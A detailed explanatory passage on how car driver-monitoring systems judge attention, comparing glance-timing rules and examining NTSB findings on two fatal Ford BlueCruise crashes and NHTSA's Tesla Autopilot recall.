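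This timer is weak because any glance at the road resets it. A driver who repeatedly reads a phone for 2.9 seconds and then looks up for 0.2 seconds never reaches a 3-second limit, despite looking away 94 percent of the time.

A cumulative window adds the glances together. Euro NCAP's *Driver Status Monitoring Spot Testing Guidance* (2023) used 10 seconds of looking away within 30 seconds, with a reset when the driver looked ahead for at least 2 seconds:

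```
start = the later of:
          30 seconds ago
          the end of the last look ahead that lasted 2 seconds or more
A     = total time off the road since start
if A ≥ 10 seconds:  label = "distracted"
```

The 2026 protocol keeps the threshold of 10 seconds looking away within a 30-second period but also accepts other strategies, and the manufacturer now declares how long the driver must look ahead to reset the count. Two cars with equally good ratings can therefore label the same driver differently.

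A draining buffer works like a small battery. It loses charge while the driver looks away and regains it while the driver looks ahead. The best-known version is AttenD, an algorithm by the researchers Kircher and Ahlström, whose buffer holds 2 seconds when full. In its basic form:

```
b = B                                    (B = 2 seconds, a full buffer)
for each frame lasting dt seconds:
    if gaze is off the road:  b = max(0, b − dt)
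    otherwise:                b = min(B, b + dt)
    if b = 0:                 label = "distracted"
```

A brief look ahead now restores only as much of the driver's allowed look-away time as the look lasted, instead of resetting it completely. Designers can also delay the restoration, on the theory that a driver needs a moment to take in the road after looking back at it.

The rules disagree about quite ordinary behaviour. This table applies the versions above to five invented drivers, with T set to 3 seconds.

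| What the driver does | Single-glance timer | Cumulative window | Draining buffer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks away once, for 3.5 seconds | Distracted after 3 s | Attentive | Distracted after 2 s |
| Repeats 1 second away, 0.5 seconds ahead | Attentive | Distracted after 14.5 s | Distracted after 4 s |
| Repeats 2.9 seconds away, 2 seconds ahead | Attentive | Attentive | Distracted after 2 s |
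| Repeats 1.9 seconds away, 2 seconds ahead | Attentive | Attentive | Attentive |
| Stares ahead, thinking about something else | Attentive | Attentive | Attentive |

The third driver looks away 59 percent of the time and triggers neither of the rules that Euro NCAP describes. The fourth looks away almost half the time and triggers none of the three rules. A rapid literature review for the European Commission found a stricter threshold in one source, looking away for more than 2 seconds in any 6-second period, which would catch the fourth driver. The review called for more research to validate this threshold, which would also catch many drivers who were only looking for an exit.

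No single rule can be right for every road, because how long a driver can safely look away depends on the traffic. An investigator who has the gaze trace can apply all three rules and check whether the conclusion holds under each. An investigator who has only a stored label of "attentive" can't do this, because the label could describe any driver in the table.

### openpilot's attention counter

When comma.ai added driver monitoring to openpilot in 2018, the system timed each glance away from the road. CleanTechnica's *Comma.ai Adds Driver Monitoring To Its Self-Driving Software Stack* (2018) reports that a visual alert appeared after the driver looked away for 2 seconds, and the car began to slow gently after 6 consecutive seconds. It also points out that a visual alert is an odd way to reach someone who is looking elsewhere.

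The later design is closer to a draining buffer. Qodo's *Testing Driver Monitoring System Behavior in OpenPilot* reproduces the file of tests that openpilot's developers use to check it. A neural network supplies the probability that a face is present, the head's orientation, the probability that each eye is visible and the probability that each is closed. It also supplies a measure of its own uncertainty about the head's orientation. The software uses such outputs to decide whether the driver is distracted in that frame, and then updates a quantity called awareness. In simplified form:

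```
awareness = 1
for each frame lasting dt seconds, while openpilot is engaged:
    face found, driver distracted:  awareness falls by dt / T
    no face found:                  awareness falls by dt / T_noface
    face found, driver attentive:   awareness rises, up to 1

    time left = awareness × T       (or × T_noface)
    time left ≤ p:  first alert
    time left ≤ q:  second alert
    time left ≤ 0:  final alert
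```

The four times are named settings in the code. With invented values of T = 10, p = 7 and q = 5 seconds, a driver who looked away and did nothing would get alerts after 3, 5 and 10 seconds. The countdown for a missing face is slower, which makes sense because the camera can lose sight of an attentive driver's face, for example because of glare.

The tests show how the counter treats drivers who try to cheat, or who are merely unlucky:

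- A driver who has reached the second alert and ducks out of the camera's view for two seconds still has the alert afterwards.
- Touching the wheel clears the second alert when the camera can't find a face. If the camera can see that the driver is distracted, a touch does nothing until the driver pays attention again.
- When a driver reappears after a spell without a detected face, half a second in view reduces the second alert to the first. Ten seconds in view clears it.
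- After the final alert, neither looking up nor touching the wheel helps. The driver has to disengage openpilot.
- At a red light the counter goes no further than the first alert, but the second follows soon after the car moves off.
- When openpilot is disengaged, there are no alerts at all, however distracted the driver is.

If the network remains too uncertain about the head's orientation for long enough, openpilot relies on wheel touches instead. This is a sensible fallback, but it makes a stretch of log without alerts ambiguous. The camera may have detected an attentive driver, or it may have detected nothing useful while the driver touched the wheel now and then. The second case has all the problems of steering-based monitoring.

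The way openpilot classifies each frame has also changed. The release notes for *openpilot 0.9.0* redefine the purpose of monitoring as answering "Is the driver ready to take over?" and describe a search for training labels that comma.ai could extract from its driving logs without paying people to label images. In 2026 the company trained its phone detection on a large vision-language model's yes-or-no answers about whether the driver in an image was using a phone. It also widened the head angle that openpilot tolerates in a turn, so that drivers could look where the car was going without setting off an alert. The same eye movements could be labeled "distracted" under one release and "attentive" under the next, so a stored label means little without the software version that produced it.

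Driver monitoring systems differ in whether they can save the camera images they use to judge attention. openpilot owners can choose to keep the images through a setting called "Record and Upload Driver Camera", and someone could then use the video to check the system's judgement. The Smart #1 also judges the driver from a camera, but according to its manual, the system does not record face information, voice or images, so it could not supply video for such a check.

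### Checking the labels

Carmakers who want Euro NCAP points submit a dossier with two rates. The true positive rate is the share of scripted distractions the system catches, and the false alert rate is the number of wrong alerts per hour of ordinary driving. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests true positive rates of 80 percent for most long glances and 60 percent for repeated short ones, with 0.05 false alerts an hour for each type, as indicative values rather than pass marks.

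Whether such a system's alerts would usually be correct depends on how often drivers are distracted. In the study that Seeing Machines summarises, long distractions occurred once every 1.1 hours and short, repeated ones once every 4.8 hours. Combining these with the suggested rates gives a rough answer:

long: (0.80 / 1.1) / (0.80 / 1.1 + 0.05) = 0.73 / 0.78 ≈ 94% of alerts correct

short: (0.60 / 4.8) / (0.60 / 4.8 + 0.05) = 0.125 / 0.175 ≈ 71% of alerts correct

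An alert for a long glance would then be quite good evidence that the glance happened. The absence of an alert would be weaker evidence that it didn't, since the system would miss one in five long distractions and two in five repeated short ones. Real glances are probably also harder to catch than the scripted ones in a test. An alert can also be missing because the 2026 protocol lets a car that can also respond with its emergency systems suppress further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first.

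Euro NCAP defines a false alert as one that doesn't fit the manufacturer's own definition of distraction. If a system should warn after 3 seconds but warns after 2, the alert counts as false even if the driver had lost track of the traffic. These error rates therefore measure how accurately the software applies the manufacturer's rule to the driver's eyes. They don't measure whether the rule identifies drivers who would fail to respond to a hazard.

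An experiment by Halin and colleagues shows that drivers can keep looking at the road while thinking about something else. Twenty-nine people each drove a simulated route six times, answering spoken addition problems such as 83 + 42 during three of the drives. They could switch adaptive cruise control on and off. On the motorway, their gaze was in the central area of the road 76.1 percent of the time in the drives without sums and 73.3 percent in the drives with them. The difference was larger between driving with cruise control on (75.8 percent) and driving with it off (71.9 percent). A monitor that took a steady gaze at the road as a sign of attention would therefore have shown a bigger rise in attention when drivers used cruise control than when they had no sums to do.

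The researchers then separated the time people spent working out sums from the gaps in between. People's gaze wandered less, both horizontally and vertically, while they were calculating, and they looked around more in the gaps. All three timing rules count only time spent looking away, so none would have registered the arithmetic as a distraction.

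## Ford BlueCruise and the camera records of two fatal crashes

Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph in early 2024 while their drivers were using BlueCruise hands-free. The crashes happened eight days apart, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and killed three people, none of them in the Fords. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. The cars in the earlier Tesla crashes measured the driver's engagement only by steering torque. These Fords also had a camera aimed at the driver, and they stored some of the results of the software's image analysis. Both cars stored the label "attentive" for the last five seconds before impact. The NTSB investigated the two crashes together and published its findings in March 2026.

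### What Ford counted as distraction

The camera sat on top of the steering column and tracked the driver's head and eyes whenever BlueCruise was on. Software assigned the driver's gaze to zones that included the windshield, the instrument cluster, the centre console, the front side windows and the footwells. Only the windshield counted as attentive, so looking out of a side window was classed as "off-road", as was looking at the floor.

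Ford's system defined distraction as looking away from the road continuously for more than 5 seconds. A driver looking at the instrument cluster at that point got a visual warning there, then a chime 3 seconds later. A driver looking anywhere else off the road got the visual warning and the chime together. If the driver still didn't look up, the car added a continuous sound and an alert the driver could feel, and finally braked to about 6 mph or to a stop.

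A glance at the windshield normally reset the 5-second timer, even if it lasted only 0.2 seconds. (After an alert for looking somewhere distant, such as the floor, the system required a longer look ahead, but Ford told the NTSB that such cases were unusual.)

BlueCruise also had a hands-required mode, in which the first warning came after 15 seconds without steering torque. In hands-free mode, the driver had to apply torque only to switch the system on. Both crash drivers were in hands-free mode, so only the camera was monitoring them. The camera was not designed to detect drowsiness or impairment. A separate Ford feature inferred drowsiness from variations in steering, but it worked only while the driver was steering.

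### What the cars kept

Each Ford had three modules that could store data about a crash. Both cars were also enrolled in two telematics programmes, Telematic One and Telematic Two.

| Source | What it was designed to store | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airbag module | The last 5 seconds: speed and pedals 5 times a second, steering angle 10 times a second | Recorded | Recorded |
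| Driver-monitoring module | 5 seconds before impact and 1 second after, 5 times a second: gaze zone, attention label and confidence in the label; one image of the driver, 2 seconds before impact | Recorded | Recorded |
| BlueCruise module | 2 seconds before impact and 3.8 after, 5 times a second: vehicle detected ahead, warnings and gaze zone; six images of the road, one per second | Nothing | Recorded, but the last 2.8 seconds were invalid |
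| Telematic One | Once a second on roads approved for hands-free use: speed, driving mode, alerts and lane markings | About 10 minutes, ending 5½ minutes before impact | Nothing from this trip |
| Telematic Two | Whenever a monitoring variable changed: gaze on or off the road, alert status and speed | From 25 minutes to 6 seconds before impact | From 16 minutes to 23 seconds before impact |

The most important data lost was the BlueCruise module's record of the San Antonio crash, which should have included images of the road and what the sensors had detected ahead. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had prevented the module from saving it. However, police footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had power. The NTSB could not determine why the recording failed.

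Investigators had gaze data from before the last five seconds partly by luck, because Ford collected Telematic Two data from a limited number of randomly selected cars, including the ones in both crashes. The programme did not record whether a chime had sounded after 5 seconds or 8. It also timed events only to the second, and the NTSB had to align its clock with the one in the driver-monitoring module.

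Ford decrypted the data from both modules for investigators. For the driver-monitoring module, it used a special tool from the camera system's supplier. The NTSB wrote that without Ford's help, neither its investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

### San Antonio: five seconds of glances

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in the centre lane of Interstate 10 hit a stopped Honda CR-V at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped, although its driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in the Ford driver's line of sight for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda in time to change lanes.

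The Ford driver had to deal with the hazard himself. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to identify a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at night and at such speeds.

In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the centre screen for a total of four seconds and at the windshield for one. The NTSB's analysis lists his glances in order as 1.4 seconds on the screen, 0.4 on the windshield, 1.6 on the screen, 0.4 on the windshield, 1.0 on the screen and 0.2 on the windshield.

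(The factual section of the same report gives the three forward glances a combined maximum of 0.4 seconds. The analysis section is almost certainly right, because its six glances add up to the full five seconds. Three separate glances sampled five times a second can't total less than 0.6 seconds anyway. The factual section may have given the longest single glance as the total.)

The stored label was "attentive" for the whole five seconds, with confidence ranging from medium to high. The label was correct by Ford's definition, since the driver had not looked away for more than five seconds at a time. The confidence rating presumably measured how likely it was that his gaze met this definition, and it could not have measured how likely he was to notice a stopped car.

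The monitoring system detected the off-road glances and assigned them to the right part of the car, but they didn't count as distraction under Ford's rule. The NTSB (2026) says in its news release that the system let these glances "go unnoticed", which blurs the difference between failing to detect a glance and not classifying it as distraction.

Telematic Two adds a record of two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each came after the driver had looked away continuously for at least 5 seconds. He had therefore been looking away since at least 13 seconds before impact when the second alert came, and was already doing so when the Honda came into view. Including his later glances away, which totaled four seconds, he looked away for at least 8 of the 12 seconds in which he could have seen it. The data don't show where he was looking during the three seconds between the second alert and the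 start of the detailed recording.

Even if the Honda was visible during one of the short glances, he may not have recognised it as a hazard. The NTSB cites a 2022 experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people watched brief clips of driving scenes. When only 1 percent of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. A stopped car on a quiet motorway is also rare, and it is harder to recognise than something swerving into the lane because the driver has to notice that it is growing larger too quickly.

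The glances were also badly timed. From 74.7 mph, the car needs about 107 metres to stop if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 1 g, which the NTSB considers typically achievable for cars like this on a dry road. The driver's first recorded glance at the road ended 3.2 seconds before impact, when he was about 107 metres from the Honda. By his next glance, it was too late to stop, though he might still have steered around the Honda or hit it more slowly.

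The single stored image, from 2 seconds before impact, shows the driver upright and facing forward, with his head slightly to the right, his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. According to the gaze data, he was looking at the centre screen at that moment, and looking down at it would make his eyelids appear lowered. Without the gaze data, the image could easily have misled investigators into thinking he was falling asleep. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

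The image also doesn't show his hands, but the NTSB wrote that, based on the image, he "was not touching the steering wheel". In the Philadelphia image, the wheel was just outside the frame. If that was also true here, the camera would have missed a hand low on the rim. Whether he was touching the wheel matters little, because BlueCruise allowed him to take his hands off, but the NTSB's statement goes beyond the evidence in the same way as treating missing torque as "hands off" in the Tesla crashes.

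The driver told police that he was following directions to a charging station and "saw a black thing, and that's about all." About two weeks later he told Ford that he might have glanced at the screen but had definitely been paying attention to the road. He did not recall any alerts, although the car had chimed twice in the half-minute before the crash. He may have forgotten the chimes because they came just before a violent crash.

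The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's distraction, likely by the navigation system, "stemming from overreliance" on the automation. It listed the Honda's position in the road and the car's failure to detect the Honda as contributing factors. The evidence of distraction is very strong. Overreliance is harder to establish, because it concerns why the driver felt able to look away. He had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, and he seemed to understand BlueCruise. The NTSB mentions no gaze alerts with a chime from the first 24 minutes of Telematic Two data. He may have supervised well until he needed directions, or made short glances like these for much of the trip. The NTSB could not determine how far back the pattern went.

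### The same glances under three rules

The driver-monitoring module's readings are detailed enough to apply the three timing rules used earlier: a timer on single glances, a cumulative window and a draining buffer. The table assumes that when the recording began, Ford's timer was at zero and a 2-second buffer was full.

| Seconds before impact | Gaze | Ford's timer at the end | Total time away | Buffer at the end |
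| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Windshield | 0 s | 1.4 s | 1.0 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 3.0 s | 0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Windshield | 0 s | 3.0 s | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 4.0 s | 0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Windshield | 0 s | 4.0 s | 0.2 s |

Ford's timer reached only 1.6 seconds, so it never went off. Euro NCAP's stricter limit of 3 seconds would have made no difference in this period. Each glance was also shorter than the 2-second maximum that US federal guidelines recommend for glances at in-car screens. A single-glance limit short enough to catch this driver would also have caught a great deal of normal driving.

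The draining buffer runs out during the second look at the screen. It holds 0.6 seconds after the first look and recovers to 1.0 during the glance ahead, so it is empty one second into the next look, 2.2 seconds before impact. (With a 0.1-second delay before refilling, it would be empty 2.3 seconds before impact.) The buffer would have produced a much better label, but not necessarily a useful warning. Under the same assumptions about reaction time and braking, a driver who responded to an alert 2.2 seconds before impact would still have hit the Honda at about 57 mph.

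A full buffer is a generous assumption, however, because the driver would have had to look ahead for at least two of the three unrecorded seconds after his last alert. If the buffer had held 1.4 seconds or less, it would have run out during the first recorded look at the screen, at least 3.6 seconds before impact.

The cumulative rule needs more than five seconds of data. The NTSB estimated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 seconds of the last 30, well over the threshold of 10. It added the 4 seconds in the detailed recording to 5 or 8 seconds for each of the two alerts:

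4 + 5 + 5 = 14 seconds

4 + 8 + 8 = 20 seconds

This slightly overstates the case. The alert 29 seconds before impact ended a look away that began at least 34 seconds before impact, so only about one second of it clearly falls within the last 30. A strict count gives 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 seconds, or 13 if the later alert came after 8 seconds. Any time he kept looking away after the chimes would add to this. Both counts reach the threshold, but the lower one only just meets it, and the clock was accurate only to about a second.

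The driver's cumulative time looking away was probably high enough to label him distracted, but there is no gaze trace for three of the seconds. Under the 2023 version of Euro NCAP's rule, looking ahead for two seconds reset the count. If he did so during that gap, only the last four seconds of looking away would have counted, and a car using that exact rule would not have labeled him distracted.

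### Philadelphia: eyes ahead

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Mach-E travelling at 72.4 mph on Interstate 95 hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius, killing the drivers of the Elantra and the Prius. According to the police report, the Prius had broken down and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help.

An alert sounded 26 seconds before impact, after the Ford driver had looked away for at least 5 seconds. According to the data, her gaze was back on the road three seconds after the alert. For the entire last five seconds before impact, the driver-monitoring module recorded her gaze on the windshield and labeled her "attentive" with high confidence.

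None of the three timing rules would have labelled her distracted in the last five seconds. She made no recorded glances away in that time, and her known time looking away in the last 30 seconds was 4 to 7 seconds, well short of 10. A stricter rule would have changed the label in San Antonio, but in this crash the problem was in the gaze data.

The only image of the driver was taken two seconds before impact. She was sitting upright with both eyes open, holding a dark object with a straight lower edge and curved corners, barely visible at the edge of the frame. The NTSB thought it resembled a phone. Phone records showed no call or text at the time of the crash, and her last call, about nine minutes earlier, lasted five seconds. Neither the NTSB nor the police were able to examine the phone's contents, so they could not tell whether she was using an app.

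### Testing the monitor in a parked car

In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested whether Ford's system could classify a driver looking at a phone as looking at the road. They used a parked Mach-E of the same model year at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan. Ford's staff made the monitoring system behave as if BlueCruise was on and connected a screen that showed which zone the software chose. Appendix C of the report describes the test.

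The investigators adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the crash image, then positioned a stand-in driver to match the driver in the image. They put two markers on the windshield just inside the attentive zone and two more just below it. The software's gaze estimates could be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the distance of the zone's lower edge, so the investigators left at least that much space between the markers and the edge to make a wrong result hard to dismiss as ordinary measurement error.

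The driver looked at each marker with no phone, with a phone held upright and with a phone held sideways. When a phone was present, he also looked at it. Each time, he confirmed that he was looking at the target, and an investigator noted the zone.

The software classified 11 of the 12 marker readings correctly. On the other, it alternated between two zones; the driver had to move his head considerably to see that marker past the phone. When he looked at the phone itself, the software classified his gaze as "front windshield" in both positions. It had estimated the direction of his gaze well enough, but the camera faced him and could not record what was between his eyes and the road.

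This was a small test, with one driver and one reported result for each combination of target and phone position. The stand-in was also three inches taller than the crash driver, so his position may not have matched hers exactly. The test still shows that the system could make this mistake, but not that the driver in Philadelphia was reading her phone. The NTSB concluded only that the system's limitations "would have permitted" her to use the phone without an alert.

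### Alcohol, speed and a blocked view

A hospital sample taken about three and a half hours after the Philadelphia crash had an alcohol level of 0.126 grams per decilitre of serum. The NTSB divided this by 1.2 to convert it to a blood level, then added back the alcohol that her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 grams per decilitre an hour:

0.126 / 1.2 + 3.5 × 0.01 = 0.14

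0.126 / 1.2 + 3.5 × 0.025 = 0.19

Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08. Another blood sample contained THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, but it was of limited use because nobody had documented when the sample was drawn.

The driver was also travelling about 27 mph over the 45 mph limit of a work zone. The bend and slope of the road limited her view of the Elantra to about 160 metres, which gave her 5 seconds at her speed and would have given her almost 8 at the limit. She may have had less time, because a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her had swerved around the stopped cars shortly before. Two seconds before impact, the BlueCruise module detected what was probably the Genesis, already in the next lane. The module stored no earlier data, so the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis had changed lanes.

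The lack of any reaction is therefore weaker evidence of distraction here than in San Antonio. Five seconds of gaze on the windshield would look the same whether she was reading a phone, was staring ahead but too drunk to respond, or saw the Elantra too late. The NTSB concluded that she had an adequate opportunity to react. It gave the probable cause as alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, together with distraction, likely by a phone, that stemmed from overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. It named her speed as a contributing factor. She was later charged with DUI homicide, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case was still pending, with no trial date.

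The NTSB also blamed Ford for letting BlueCruise run at that speed. Ford offered a version of cruise control that follows posted speed limits, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it, and they could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. None of the car's recorders stored whether this feature was on. The NTSB inferred that it was off, because 72 mph is more than 20 over the posted 45. That inference depends on the car's camera having read the work-zone signs, because the car's map still had a limit of 55, which would have allowed 75. The inference is reasonable because the signs were clearly visible, but a record of whether the feature was on would have settled the question.

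### Ford's response and the recommendations

According to ArcaMax, Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol impairment a key factor. Her statement about defects is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because in San Antonio the monitor worked as Ford had designed it, and the NTSB objected to the design. Her emphasis on alcohol fits the Philadelphia crash much better than the San Antonio crash, where police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver and the driver who had been drinking was in the stopped Honda.

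The NTSB wrote that monitoring drivers with both a camera and steering torque is an improvement on using torque alone, because a camera provides direct information about where the driver is looking. But BlueCruise did not use torque to monitor the driver in hands-free mode, so neither driver was monitored both ways.

One of the NTSB's two recommendations to Ford, H-26-5, concerns driver monitoring in new vehicles. It asks for three changes:

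- The system should warn drivers about short distractions that accumulate over a prolonged period. This directly addresses the pattern in San Antonio.
- It should distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object, such as a phone, in front of it. This is probably the hardest change, because a camera on the steering column may see only the edge of the object, as in Philadelphia. Ford might need to recognise phones from partial views or add a camera elsewhere.
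- It should time its alerts to minimise how long drivers look away. With a 3-second limit, the alert 8 seconds before the San Antonio crash would have come at least two seconds earlier, while the Ford was still more than 300 metres from the Honda.

In the other recommendation, H-26-6, the NTSB asks Ford to require automatic emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise use and to set speed tolerances that suit the system's abilities, the traffic and the road. The NTSB addressed its recommendations on recording to the federal regulator, and neither of its recommendations to Ford involves storing more data.

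Even a monitor that met all of these requests would not make people good at supervising automation. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in her *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* that she avoids lane-centring in her own car because she knows she will get distracted. In its report, the NTSB describes monitoring as only one approach and says a stronger one is to design the automation so that drivers stay involved, for example by letting them share the steering.

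Both crash cars ran BlueCruise 1.0, and Ford has since updated the system. The latest version as of December 2026 was 1.4, according to Dnistran in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* says the NTSB found that even the newest versions would not have prevented the crashes, but the agency's final report contains no such finding.

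Ford is developing a second generation of BlueCruise in-house and plans to introduce it in 2027. It will still need a supervising driver. Tim Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that the company expects to collect more data from this version than from current cars. Ford wants the data to train its driving software. Training requires video of the road, but not necessarily a record of where the driver was looking.

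## Tesla's cabin camera from the 2023 recall to 2026

Tesla built its driver monitoring around steering torque. In 2021 it also began using the cabin camera above the rearview mirror to "detect and alert driver inattentiveness while Autopilot is engaged", according to release notes reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension*. Torque remained the main check, Electrek reports, while the camera checked whether the driver was watching the road or using a handheld device. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. By 2024 the camera had become the main check.

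### How NHTSA judged 956 crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety in the United States and, unlike the NTSB, can order a recall. NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. By August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been on.

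NHTSA set aside 489 of them, mostly because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or there was too little data. The 489 also included 75 crashes that involved the beta version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which also drives on city streets. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard.
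- In 145, the car lost grip on a wet or slippery road.
- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident.

For the frontal crashes, investigators used video and vehicle data to estimate when the hazard would have come into an engaged driver's view, and measured the time from then until impact. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results for the 109 crashes with enough data:

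| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Even at 70 mph, a car can stop on a dry road in about 97 metres, using the reaction time and braking the NTSB assumed for San Antonio. At a steady 70 mph, it would cover that distance in 3.1 seconds, so the 59 drivers who had at least five seconds could probably have stopped. Some of those with two to five seconds could not have, but they might have steered away or slowed down.

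NHTSA also looked at what drivers did in 135 incidents. Drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all in 82 percent of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78 percent. These figures are strong evidence that most of the drivers were not ready to take over. They don't show why, because a driver looking at a phone and one watching the road and waiting for Autopilot to brake would both brake late.

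According to NHTSA, these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". The agency had already found in 2022 that many drivers had their hands on the wheel but did nothing to avoid the crash, as Fortune (2022) reported. The four crashes that the NTSB investigated showed the same pattern in a much smaller sample. Meeting Tesla's criteria therefore did not guarantee that a driver was supervising the car. Because NHTSA's sample contains only crashes, it does not show how often drivers who met the criteria were inattentive.

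The accidental shut-offs show another problem with using torque to detect the driver's hands. The car treated a light pull on the wheel as evidence that the driver's hands were there, but a stronger pull cancelled the automated steering and left cruise control running. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver's torque had overridden Autopilot. Competing systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering when the driver steered and then resumed it. In the Tesla crashes, torque showed that the driver had touched the wheel, but the driver may not have known that the car had stopped steering.

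### The recall and the query into its remedy

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, every one it had built with Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that in some circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but was acting to resolve the investigation.

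The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, added checks for use outside controlled-access highways, and suspended drivers from using Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to take responsibility for the car. Tesla said the update would encourage drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road.

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024, concluding that a weak system for keeping drivers engaged, combined with Autopilot's permissive operation, had left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. It opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update, none with a recorded injury, and concerns from preliminary tests of updated cars. It also notes that owners had to opt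 in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

It is impossible to tell from twenty crashes whether the update made Autopilot safer without knowing how many miles the updated cars had driven. The objection to making the restriction opt-in applies regardless of the crash rate, because the drivers who most need the restriction are probably the least likely to choose it.

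By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't measure whether drivers paid more attention afterward. The query still appears to be open as of December 2026.

### From hands on the wheel to eyes on the road

Within months of the recall, Tesla reduced its reliance on steering-wheel torque to monitor drivers. In its notes for software version 2024.9.5, quoted by Notebookcheck, Tesla said monitoring "now primarily relies on the cabin camera". Torque became a fallback for cars without a cabin camera, drivers wearing sunglasses or low-brimmed hats, and poor visibility in the cabin.

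The written rule changed later. Tesla's manuals differ by model and market, and these three versions show how:

| Manual | What the driver must do | What the car checks | Suspension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Model S, April 2025 | Watch the road with hands on the wheel at all times | Camera; torque if the camera can't clearly see the hands and arms | One week after five "strikeouts"; each expires after 7 days without another |
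| New Zealand Model Y, July 2026 | Watch the road and be ready to take over | The same | The same, but strikeouts expire after 3.5 days |
| 2012–2020 Model S, August 2026 | Watch the road with hands on the wheel at all times | Torque, or use of certain controls | One week after three strikeouts, which expire after 3.5 days |

In 2025, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's US Model S manual, described FSD as "a hands-on feature", but a driver whom the camera could see clearly no longer had to move the wheel to prove that their hands were on it. The July 2026 edition for New Zealand drops the hands-on instruction. The version for the older Model S keeps it, but according to that version, the car counts a driver's hands as detected if the driver uses a turn signal or a steering-wheel button. This shows that a hand was on a control for a moment, which is weaker evidence than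 a grip on the wheel.

The New Zealand manual describes the current alerts. If the driver repeatedly looks away, the touchscreen displays a warning that disappears when the driver looks back. If the camera can't clearly see the driver's hands and arms, the screen periodically displays a prompt to apply a slight turning force to the wheel. A driver who keeps ignoring these prompts gets escalating warnings and then loses FSD for the rest of the drive, which counts as a strikeout. If the driver still doesn't steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and stops.

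The manual does not give the time limits or define "repeatedly", so outsiders can't test Tesla's rule on a recorded sequence of glances the way they can with Ford's 5-second timer.

The suspension policy is fairly lenient. A driver who got a strikeout every four days would get about 91 in a year and never be suspended, because each would expire before the next. Under the 7-day rule, strikeouts would have had to be more than a week apart for this to happen. A driver who responds to each warning in time still never gets a strikeout.

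Tesla's 2025 and 2026 manuals both prohibit handheld devices, and both describe a reminder to pay attention if the camera detects one. The 2025 reminder also told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Looking for the device itself addresses a weakness in Ford's system, which classified a driver looking at a phone in front of the windshield as looking at the road. Tesla's camera is also better placed to see a phone because it points down from above the mirror. But the manual gives no detection rate, so it is unclear how well this works.

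Camera images do not leave the car unless the owner has turned on data sharing, according to Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning*. The FSD chapter describes only one lasting measure of attention, the number of strikeouts remaining. This count omits every warning that the driver answered, and it doesn't distinguish between drivers, because a strikeout by anyone who uses the car counts towards the same suspension.

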